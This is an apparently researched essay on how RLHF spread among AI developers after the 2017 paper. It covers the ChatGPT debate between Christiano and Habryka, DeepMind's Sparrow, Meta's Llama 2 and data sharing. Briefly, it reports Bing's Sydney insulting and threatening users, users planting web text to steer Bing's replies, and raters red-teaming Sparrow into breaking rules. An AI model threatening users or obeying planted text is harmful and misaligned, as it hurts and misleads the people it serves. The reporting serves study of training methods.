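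Differences between base models also make it hard to isolate the effect of RLHF. Participants in the discussion believed that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both started from GPT-3.5, while the original GPT-3 model, davinci, did not. Comparing davinci with ChatGPT therefore measured more than a year of other progress along with the effect of RLHF. It was less certain that the two newer models had exactly the same starting point, and some participants suspected that OpenAI had given text-davinci-003 additional pretraining.

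It is also unclear how closely ChatGPT resembled text-davinci-003. Requests from ChatGPT's web page carried the model name "text-davinci-002-render", although OpenAI's announcement described PPO training. Some users thought ChatGPT's biggest advantage was that it remembered more of a conversation. One user's experiment suggested it could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, an improvement with no obvious connection to human feedback.

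The InstructGPT paper is still the better controlled evidence, and it found that RLHF clearly outperformed supervised training in models of the same size. But its supervised model was not trained on filtered samples of the kind OpenAI used for text-davinci-002, so the gap between the two later models might have been smaller. Few of the InstructGPT prompts were chat, whereas ChatGPT became known for conversation.

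### Christiano's and Habryka's explanations

Christiano thought RLHF accounted for little of ChatGPT's success and that three other factors mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were meant for developers. It had also made ChatGPT much easier to try. Finally, the public had not noticed how good GPT-3 was or how much language models had improved since, so people saw several years of progress at once. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

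Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his essay, disagreed. He wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he later credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He argued that a company needs to stop its chatbot from saying offensive or controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He thought it would be much harder to teach a model such fine distinctions by writing example answers than by having people judge the model's own answers.

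They also argued about how much ChatGPT itself had mattered. Habryka estimated that it had added $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano at first found implausible. Habryka then explained that he was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano replied that he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. This brought them closer to agreement on ChatGPT's importance, but they still disagreed widely about how much of it to attribute to RLHF.

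Both men had a stake in this question. The criticism Christiano was answering is weaker if RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT. Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI systems, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right.

Habryka's opening claim is too strong, because GPT-3.5 was a better base model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had also changed the interface and the price. Christiano's explanation also has a problem, because a chat interface had not been enough to make earlier systems popular. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped some months before, which was one reason some OpenAI employees expected little from ChatGPT. One participant in the discussion thought earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker. If so, most of Christiano's explanation would still hold, but the base model would matter more and the format less.

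Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, as Patel noted when interviewing him in 2024. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of the interview, Schulman said that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 could have come close to ChatGPT. This supports Christiano's view, but the evidence is weak because it is a machine's paraphrase of a remark made eighteen months after the launch.

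To measure how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, OpenAI would have had to give some users ChatGPT and others a chatbot with the same base model, interface and price but only supervised training. It published no such experiment. A single launch can show that a method is good enough for a product that millions of people want, and it can reveal faults that a small group of paid labellers would miss. It cannot show that the method was necessary, because every user gets the same product. OpenAI's strongest RLHF model for developers, the chat format and free access also arrived within days of each other, so the lack of RLHF and the lack of a free chat interface could equally explain why text-davinci-002 had caused no sensation in eight months.

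### The early Bing chatbot as a second case

The chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing soon provided a comparison with ChatGPT. Microsoft unveiled it on 7 February 2023, according to Neuron Makers' *Code Red*. It was also conversational, and Microsoft confirmed the next month that it ran on GPT-4, a stronger base model than ChatGPT's. Within days of the launch, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Many called it Sydney, its internal code name.

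Habryka saw this as support for his position. He believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, supervised training on chat transcripts, and he considered the result "economically unviable". If so, a strong base model and a chat format were not enough for a product that a large company could safely sell. He added that users of 4chan, an internet forum known for provoking chatbots, had been playing with ChatGPT for some time with much less disastrous results.

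His premise about the training is the weak point, because it came from guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen and not from anything Microsoft had disclosed. Even if Branwen guessed correctly, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Another participant pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

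Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to training. It read web pages while answering, and some users put text online for it to find, hoping to steer its replies. ChatGPT did not search the web at the time, so users could not steer it this way.

Sydney is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft's problem was a lack of RLHF, but it did expose a weakness in the argument that RLHF had only a modest effect. Branwen observed that average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. Someone else in the discussion guessed that RLHF and supervised training differ only modestly in producing good answers and more in avoiding bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about why people liked ChatGPT, and Habryka about why a company could keep it online. OpenAI's announcement credited RLHF with "substantial reductions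 in harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave no measurements of their size.

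## How quickly other developers adopted the method

Anthropic and DeepMind had both used RLHF on language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu released products that used the method in March 2023, and Meta and Google followed later that year. The first of these products came only about four months after ChatGPT, but about six years after the 2017 paper.

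### Anthropic's experiments before ChatGPT

Anthropic published its first work on human preferences, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), in December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT paper. The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they tried the simplest techniques first. One was a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They also compared two ways of using human data, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. One was to train a model to imitate good answers, and the other was to train a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model.

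The preference models did much better when answers could be better or worse by degrees, as summaries can. They had little advantage when an answer was simply right or wrong, as when code passes or fails a test. Comparisons therefore seemed most useful for the open-ended requests people bring to a chatbot. The team also reduced the number of comparisons it needed by first training the preference model on public data that reflects people's preferences, from Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues discussed RL mainly as a later use for these models.

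The full method followed in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and chose the worse one. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

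Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this. But the team thought asking workers to choose the worse reply had been a mistake for this purpose, because the resulting data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but taught the model little about good behaviour.

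For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the preference model and the policy roughly weekly and gave the new versions to the workers. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real tasks. The result is notable because the judgements were fairly noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% between researchers and labellers in OpenAI's summarising project.

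They also tested for over-optimisation by splitting the comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward and the other checked the result. The two agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. For much of the training, the gain in reward also followed a simple pattern:

$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

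where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. To double the gain, the model had to move about four times as far by this measure.

Unlike InstructGPT, Anthropic's larger models mostly did better on standard tests after RLHF, and only the small ones got worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without this kind of training. Their paper, published more than seven months before ChatGPT, gave developers a reason to adopt RLHF regardless of what competitors did.

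Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By then it had replaced human judgements of harm with an AI model's, but *Constitutional AI* (2022) shows that the company still trained its initial helpful models on human comparisons.

### DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind's first language model trained with RLHF, the 280-billion-parameter GopherCite, appeared in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described the model. GopherCite answered factual questions using pages from Google Search and attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer, so that a person judging the answer could check it without doing separate research.

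DeepMind trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers, rated only by people who had agreed with its researchers on at least 85% of a test set. It then used the reward model both to train GopherCite with RL and to pick the best of many answers GopherCite had written. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the quotation.

| How GopherCite produced the answer | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
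|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| RL, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| RL, best of 64 or 16 answers | 75% | 67% |

RL improved GopherCite's first answer by about ten points, but using the reward model to pick from many answers helped more. On the short questions, the best result used no RL, although each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. Human comparisons clearly helped, and much of the benefit came from this filtering. Quoting web pages did not make GopherCite more truthful on TruthfulQA, because a web page can support a false claim.

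Sparrow, which DeepMind presented in September 2022, was much closer to ChatGPT. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to hold conversations and search the web when it needed evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, including rules against offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings. Some raters chose the best of several replies, while others were each given one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it.

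DeepMind trained a separate reward model to estimate whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. This mattered because RL on people's preferences alone made people like the replies more but also made the model break more rules. After training with both rewards, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against medical advice, stereotypes and insults. DeepMind had collected less data for these rules, partly to protect its raters from distressing material.

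### Why DeepMind did not release a chatbot first

DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper and had a working chatbot by September 2022, so it already had the method. Glaese and colleagues gave one reason for not releasing the chatbot, writing that their rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". They wrote this before ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence of DeepMind's reasons than explanations the company gave after a competitor had succeeded.

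*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow later that year. The magazine attributed the delay to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and Demis Hassabis told it that caution was right. Google also had a reason to wait because, as CNBC reported in December 2022, its executives had told staff that wrong answers could damage its reputation more than a start-up's.

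The companies seem to have differed mainly in their willingness to release a flawed chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that it wrote plausible nonsense, while DeepMind held back Sparrow and Anthropic held back an early version of Claude.

The dates also weaken one version of the cooperation explanation, that working with OpenAI in 2017 gave DeepMind a lasting advantage over organisations that had not taken part. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, published its full method within weeks of GopherCite. The comparison is imperfect because many of Anthropic's researchers had come from OpenAI. DeepMind also had Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, who worked on both GopherCite and Sparrow. In the GopherCite paper, though, Menick and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on text, as well as the joint 2017 paper, for their overall approach.

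### Google's change of method

Google's researchers had chosen a different way to use human judgements. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a 137-billion-parameter model for conversation. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply was sensible, then whether it was specific and whether it was interesting. Other labels covered safety. If someone writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit almost any statement.

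LaMDA learned to predict these labels. It then wrote several candidate replies, removed those it predicted to be unsafe and ranked the rest. People did not choose between pairs of replies, and training did not use RL, so LaMDA used human feedback but not the method as defined here. Google shared many of OpenAI's goals, including safer and more accurate replies, so RLHF was not the only approach open to a large company in early 2022.

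ChatGPT changed Google's priorities within weeks. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that the company's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and in March it opened Bard to the public in the US and UK. In April it announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and in May it moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2.

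This is strong evidence that competition sped up Google's product, but not that it changed the training method. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes the PaLM 2 version of Bard only as having an "older post-training recipe". Post-training is everything a developer does after a model has learned to predict text, so this description doesn't establish whether Bard used RLHF before Gemini replaced PaLM 2 in it.

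For Gemini, Google used the same three stages that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, and it kept collecting data and updating the reward model as the policy improved. *Gemini* cites InstructGPT for the supervised stage and Anthropic's 2022 paper for the RL stage, but does not give the number of comparisons or raters.

It does include one of the few published measurements of what RLHF added to a commercial model. On questions about images, raters compared a version trained with RLHF to one with only supervised training. The RLHF version scored 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference, which is a real but fairly small advantage.

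By December 2023 Google had moved from LaMDA's ratings to the method that OpenAI and Anthropic had described. It may have been copying a successful competitor. The merger with DeepMind may also have led to the change, since DeepMind's staff already knew how to train language models this way.

### Meta's Llama 2

Meta gave the fullest account of any large company that adopted RLHF after ChatGPT. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, which Meta released for download in July 2023. They wrote that earlier open models were not suitable substitutes for products such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and presented Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, as a possible substitute. Few technical papers in this history name competitors' products as the standard to meet, so the comparison supports the view that rivalry explains the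 decision to build a chatbot.

Meta's researchers chose RLHF for more practical reasons. Many of them had at first preferred supervised training, and RL seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to people who worked on language. They collected 27,540 example conversations, then compared 180 of the human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. Paying people to choose between answers now seemed more useful than paying them to write more examples, so Meta shifted its budget toward those comparisons.

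It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, roughly nine times as many as Anthropic had used in 2022. It also trained on public comparisons, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Raters stated how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta built this into the penalty for training the reward model:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

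Here $\sigma$ converts the gap in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the margin $m$ is larger when the rater expressed a stronger preference. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the other 2. With no margin, the penalty is 0.31, as in the earlier example. With a margin of 1, it rises to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin partly addresses a weakness seen in the 2018 Atari experiments, where comparisons recorded which clip was better but not by how much.

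Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because it was difficult for a single model to do well on both. On safety comparisons, the safety model predicted the rater's choice 94% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible.

Llama 2-Chat went through five rounds of training. In the first four, Meta used rejection sampling. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. Meta added PPO only in the fifth round. One earlier version got worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the previous round's answers. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data.

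The finished 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text on 0.01% of a standard set of prompts, down from 24.6% before fine-tuning. Its score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 50% to 64%. These gains reflect supervised training, RLHF and several safety techniques together, so they don't show how much comparisons contributed. Touvron and colleagues nevertheless came to believe in the value of comparisons, arguing that people can recognise better answers than they could write themselves.

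### Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT. When it unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023, it listed RLHF among the chatbot's techniques but gave little detail. Alibaba announced its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, the next month. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report*, published that September, described a reward model and PPO training much like OpenAI's.

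Two younger companies, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, used a variant called direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, and *Mistral 7B* (2023) described a chat version trained only on public instruction data. Mistral added direct preference optimisation for its next chat model, Mixtral Instruct, in December. DeepSeek used the technique for its first general chat model, released in November 2023, then moved to RL with learned reward models for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

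Elon Musk's company xAI announced its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. When describing the model, xAI mentioned feedback from people and from an earlier Grok model, but it did not say whether people had compared answers or whether it had used RL.

| Developer | First documented research use on language models | First product | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preference models, December 2021; full RLHF, April 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Procedure, results and some of the comparisons |
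| DeepMind | GopherCite, March 2022 | None before it merged with Google Brain | Procedure and results |
| Google | None in LaMDA, which used ratings | Bard, March 2023; RLHF documented for Gemini, December 2023 | Stages of training, but not the amount of data |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | Procedure, data counts and the finished models |
| Baidu | No separate study before the product | Ernie Bot, March 2023 | Little beyond the name of the method |
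| Alibaba | *Qwen Technical Report*, September 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen, April 2023 | Procedure, five months after the product |
| Mistral | No separate study before the product | First chat model, September 2023; preference training, December 2023 | Use of direct preference optimisation |
| DeepSeek | No separate study before the product | DeepSeek chat model, November 2023 | Use of direct preference optimisation |
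| xAI | None | Grok, November 2023 | Use of human and AI feedback, without details |

### How the starting date changes the lag

The next table shows how long each developer took to adopt the method, counting from the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT's release. It leaves out Alibaba and xAI because it is unclear whether their first products used human comparisons.

| Product | After June 2017 | After March 2022 | After 30 November 2022 |
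|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Ernie Bot, March 2023 | 5 years 9 months | 12 months | Under 4 months |
| Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | 6 years 1 month | 16 months | Under 8 months |
| DeepSeek's chat model, November 2023 | 6 years 5 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Gemini and Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 | 6 years 6 months | 21 months | Just over 12 months |

The lag is therefore about six years counting from the 2017 paper, one to two years from the InstructGPT paper, or four months to a year from ChatGPT. Each figure measures something different, so no single one is correct. Nobody could have built a useful chatbot from the 2017 paper with the language models of the time. The InstructGPT paper is a better starting point for measuring how fast companies could copy a published method. Counting from ChatGPT measures how fast they reacted to a commercial success.

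The products also all came out within nine months of each other, after a wait of nearly six years, so something that affected all these companies probably changed shortly before. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, and Llama 2-Chat fits that explanation well, since Meta described the model as the result of "several months of research". But the InstructGPT paper had come out less than nine months before ChatGPT, and base models were improving throughout this period, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of the three.

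Research publication dates are a better guide to adoption than product release dates. GopherCite, Anthropic's full method and Sparrow all came out before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can have influenced at most DeepMind's and Anthropic's decisions about releasing a product. GopherCite and Anthropic's method came out so soon after the InstructGPT paper that their developers must have started work before they could read it.

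### Whether adoption was nearly universal

Many developers doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF. Lambert, who worked on open models at the time, recalled that the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was very popular. Instruction tuning is another name for supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers. Well-known open models of that spring, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Dolly, used only supervised training, partly because groups outside the large companies could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data.

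Some of these models still benefited indirectly from human comparisons. Researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca on answers generated by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Alpaca could pick up some of that model's behavior even though the Stanford researchers had collected no comparisons themselves.

The best-known challenge to RLHF came from Meta in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reward model and no RL. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use when responding to people.

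Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good | Other model's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

The middle column includes ties, which makes LIMA look stronger than a count of its wins would. The comparison also can't show what RLHF adds, because none of these competitors started from LIMA's base model. A direct test would have trained LIMA further with human comparisons and checked whether people preferred the result. Zhou and colleagues did train a version of Alpaca from the same base model as LIMA, using 52 times as many examples, and LIMA beat it. This is good evidence that a few excellent examples train a model better than many mediocre ones, but neither model used RLHF.

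The test was also easier in some ways than public use. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and they acknowledged that the writers of the training and test prompts had been in contact. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, which would be a serious weakness in a public product.

Two months later, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which was trained using over a million human comparisons. Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao had worked on both *LIMA* and Llama 2. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues agreed with *LIMA* that the quality of examples mattered more than the quantity, and they set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a smaller, better set. But they disagreed that training on examples was enough. Lambert thought *LIMA* had drawn the wrong lesson from a correct observation, since a few thousand examples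 can greatly change a model's style without improving it much on harder tasks.

According to Lambert, training on preferences had become a basic requirement for a good model by late 2023. The table of developers supports this if direct preference optimisation counts as training on preferences. It does not support the stricter claim that nearly every developer fitted a reward model to human choices and then used RL, because Mistral and DeepSeek at first did neither, and xAI did not say whether it did.

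A company that says it used RLHF may mean PPO on human comparisons or something much simpler. Lambert noted that soon after ChatGPT's release people used the term for everything a developer does after pretraining. Meta used it for four rounds of rejection sampling, which resembles the filtered supervised training behind text-davinci-002, except that a reward model picked the answers.

Missing documents can make a company seem to have adopted the method later than it did, or not at all. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers published very little about how they trained and tested their reward models. Alibaba's first chatbot was on the market for five months before the company described its method, so a developer's silence at launch is weak evidence that it did not use human comparisons. The dates in the table are the latest at which each company could have started, and some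 probably started earlier.

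## How the method passed between companies through papers, staff, data and code

A developer that wanted to use RLHF in 2023 needed a procedure, people who could make it work, software for a large training run and thousands of human comparisons. Competitors supplied some of each, often without intending to help.

### Papers that contained a usable recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was detailed enough for another team to build a reward model from it. Ouyang and colleagues gave the exact formula for the training penalty, the Bradley–Terry penalty averaged over all pairs in a labeller's ranking.

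They also warned against shuffling all the pairs into one dataset. When they did this, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted its training data too closely and predicted new comparisons less well. Each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model was learning from the same text repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also reduced computation, because the network read each of the nine answers once instead of working through 36 pairs separately.

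The paper also described how OpenAI chose and instructed its labellers. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers, both on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. The paper included part of the labelling instructions. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. But these instructions were for the final evaluation, which had different priorities from training, so a developer that copied them would have collected somewhat different training data from OpenAI's.

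OpenAI released samples of the models' answers, but it kept the comparisons, the customers' prompts and the models themselves.

Meta had no part in the 2017 project, so its Llama 2 shows how far a company could get with published papers. Touvron and colleagues wrote that their basic reward-model penalty was consistent with InstructGPT's, and they cited Anthropic's work on picking the best of several answers and on the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Google's Gemini report also cited papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. These citations are strong evidence that published work supplied the design, but weaker evidence that nothing else was needed, because researchers seldom credit what a new colleague told them.

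Developers sometimes needed more than the original paper to use a method successfully. Direct preference optimisation, the simpler variant that Mistral and DeepSeek used, appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalled that nobody trained an influential model with it until the autumn. The successful models all depended on a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the model, and it took a few months for someone to find this and publish the result. Lambert worked on two of those models, so he saw this first-hand, but he also has a stake in how important the discovery looks.

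The best evidence that the method spread through publication is Meta's report, which shows that the company read OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods. Meta didn't need an agreement with either company to do so.

### Researchers who changed employers

Several of the people who developed the method later worked for a competitor.

| Researcher | Earlier work on the method | Later employers and work |
|---|---|---|
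| Dario Amodei | The joint papers and OpenAI's first two papers on text | Co-founded Anthropic; co-wrote its 2022 RLHF paper |
| Tom Brown | The 2017 paper, at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic; co-wrote its 2022 RLHF paper |
| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT, at OpenAI | Anthropic: preference models and RLHF |
| Geoffrey Irving | The 2018 Atari paper and the first paper on text, at OpenAI | DeepMind: GopherCite and Sparrow |
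| Jan Leike | The joint papers, at DeepMind | OpenAI from 2021: InstructGPT and ChatGPT; Anthropic from 2024 |
| John Schulman | PPO, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, at OpenAI | Anthropic in 2024; the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |

These moves explain much of Anthropic's early start, because its staff didn't have to wait for OpenAI to publish before they could begin. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said the company began with seven people who had moved together from OpenAI. Dario Amodei listed the original work on human preferences among the group's earlier projects. Askell was an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's RLHF paper, which came out a few weeks apart.

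Anthropic is weak evidence that the method spread between independent rivals. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory except OpenAI had built an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. He set Anthropic aside because it consisted "in substantial parts" of the same employees as OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had trained GopherCite and Sparrow by then. But DeepMind was not independent either, since its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper and it had hired Irving. Meta is a much better test of independent spread, although its work appeared after ChatGPT.

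Researchers also shared knowledge without changing companies. In their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic thanked Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton and Jeff Wu, who had just co-written the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI, for comments on the draft. So researchers at the two companies were still sharing unpublished work about a year after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

The former OpenAI staff did not bring a finished system to Anthropic, however. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built Anthropic's software for RL on large language models and wrote its version of PPO. The team acknowledged that it had little experience of using RL on such models and had run into stability problems. Unlike OpenAI, it skipped the stage of imitating labellers' answers, and its preference models were much larger. The former OpenAI staff seem to have brought a good understanding of the method and confidence that it was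 worth pursuing, more than a procedure they could copy.

Knowledge also moved to OpenAI. Leike wrote on his website that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind. According to Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he spent four years there working on RLHF and related methods before joining OpenAI in early 2021. The InstructGPT project, which he helped lead, therefore drew on experience he had gained at DeepMind.

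Staff moves are hard to attribute to just one of the three explanations. Competition for researchers raised their pay and gave them several places to go, which supports the rivalry explanation. But the Amodeis said they left OpenAI because they wanted a whole organisation devoted to one research bet, on making large models safe as they grew, and they did not cite a better offer. They were advertising jobs at the time, so they had a reason to describe the split in friendly terms.

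Cooperation between companies explains these moves less well, because no company chose to lose these people. The joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind might still have made some moves easier. Leike already knew Amodei and Christiano from the 2017 paper when he moved to OpenAI, although he has not said that this led to his move.

The staff moves clearly required more than one employer doing similar work. Those employers did not have to be rivals, since researchers also move between universities and take their knowledge with them. Rivalry can even slow moves where the law allows agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce such agreements, but *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them in Britain to keep some staff from working for competitors for up to a year.

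### Shared comparisons and training software

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons from its 2022 paper at once and the harmlessness comparisons later. Bai and colleagues argued that releasing such data should be normal practice. They thought companies might cite users' privacy as a reason for secrecy, so they proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. They also suggested that an independent organisation with ethical and legal expertise could produce a high-quality set of comparisons for everyone. They worried that alignment would become a commercial "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and that this would make AI systems in general less safe.

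Meta used the data the following year. Llama 2's preference data included about 166,000 comparisons from Anthropic and 190,000 from OpenAI, together roughly 12% of the 2.9 million total. Another million came from Stack Exchange. Meta used these outside comparisons to start training its reward models while it was still collecting its own. It kept them afterwards because they did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. For the safety reward model, Meta used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data.

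Borrowed data could save Meta time at the beginning, but it could not replace Meta's own. Touvron and colleagues tested several reward models on comparisons between Llama 2-Chat's answers. A public reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant picked the more helpful answer 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while Meta's picked it 63% of the time. Open Assistant had built its model on a much smaller network, which may explain part of the gap. But Meta also found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the chatbot changes, so it collected comparisons of new answers before each round of training. A competitor's older dataset could not include those answers.

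Released data also reflects the habits of the people who produced it. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers made about 80% of the comparisons. The company did not expect workers to check facts carefully, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A model trained on the data could learn the same preference.

Free software mattered most to smaller groups. Lambert helped develop TRL, an open library for training language models with RL and preference data. Its PPO code followed the structure of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, so a student or start-up could run a version of OpenAI's procedure without writing it from scratch. There is less evidence that the largest developers relied on such libraries. Anthropic wrote its own software, and OpenAI's team had spent much of 2018 and 2019 writing theirs.

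Publication can also explain how the method spread through shared data and software. Bai and colleagues released their files partly to help researchers work together on safety, but Meta could download them without working with Anthropic.

### Labelling firms that served competing developers

Companies could soon buy human comparisons. Scale AI provided labellers for all three of OpenAI's projects on text, and Meta used outside vendors for Llama 2. The quality of the labels could vary by vendor, since Touvron and colleagues found that different vendors' data could produce markedly different models.

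Lambert says a typical small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrives in weekly batches. Buyers often discard more of the early batches, while the labellers are still learning the task, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team new to this may not be ready to use the data when it arrives, and Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a finished model.

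Vendors made adoption much easier for companies with money. A new developer could hire a trained workforce instead of recruiting its own, as OpenAI had partly done through Upwork. But vendors tend to serve large or famous customers first, and their standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data. So although vendors helped Meta catch up, they also made it harder for others to benefit from the data Meta bought.

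It is less clear whether vendors passed one customer's methods to another. Labellers who had worked for OpenAI could bring their experience to the next project, but no public document shows a vendor reusing a customer's instructions. Customers were worried enough about this to act. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Developers had accepted sharing a supplier with their competitors until a competitor owned part of it.

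Rivalry explains the spread through data better than the spread through papers, staff or code, because developers that wanted to catch up quickly could pay for labelling that they had no time to organise themselves. The evidence is indirect, since a company without competitors would also have needed labellers.

### Training on a competitor's outputs

Some developers trained their models on the output of a competitor's model instead of using human labellers, a practice called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca was trained on another model's answers, and later projects also used models' judgements.

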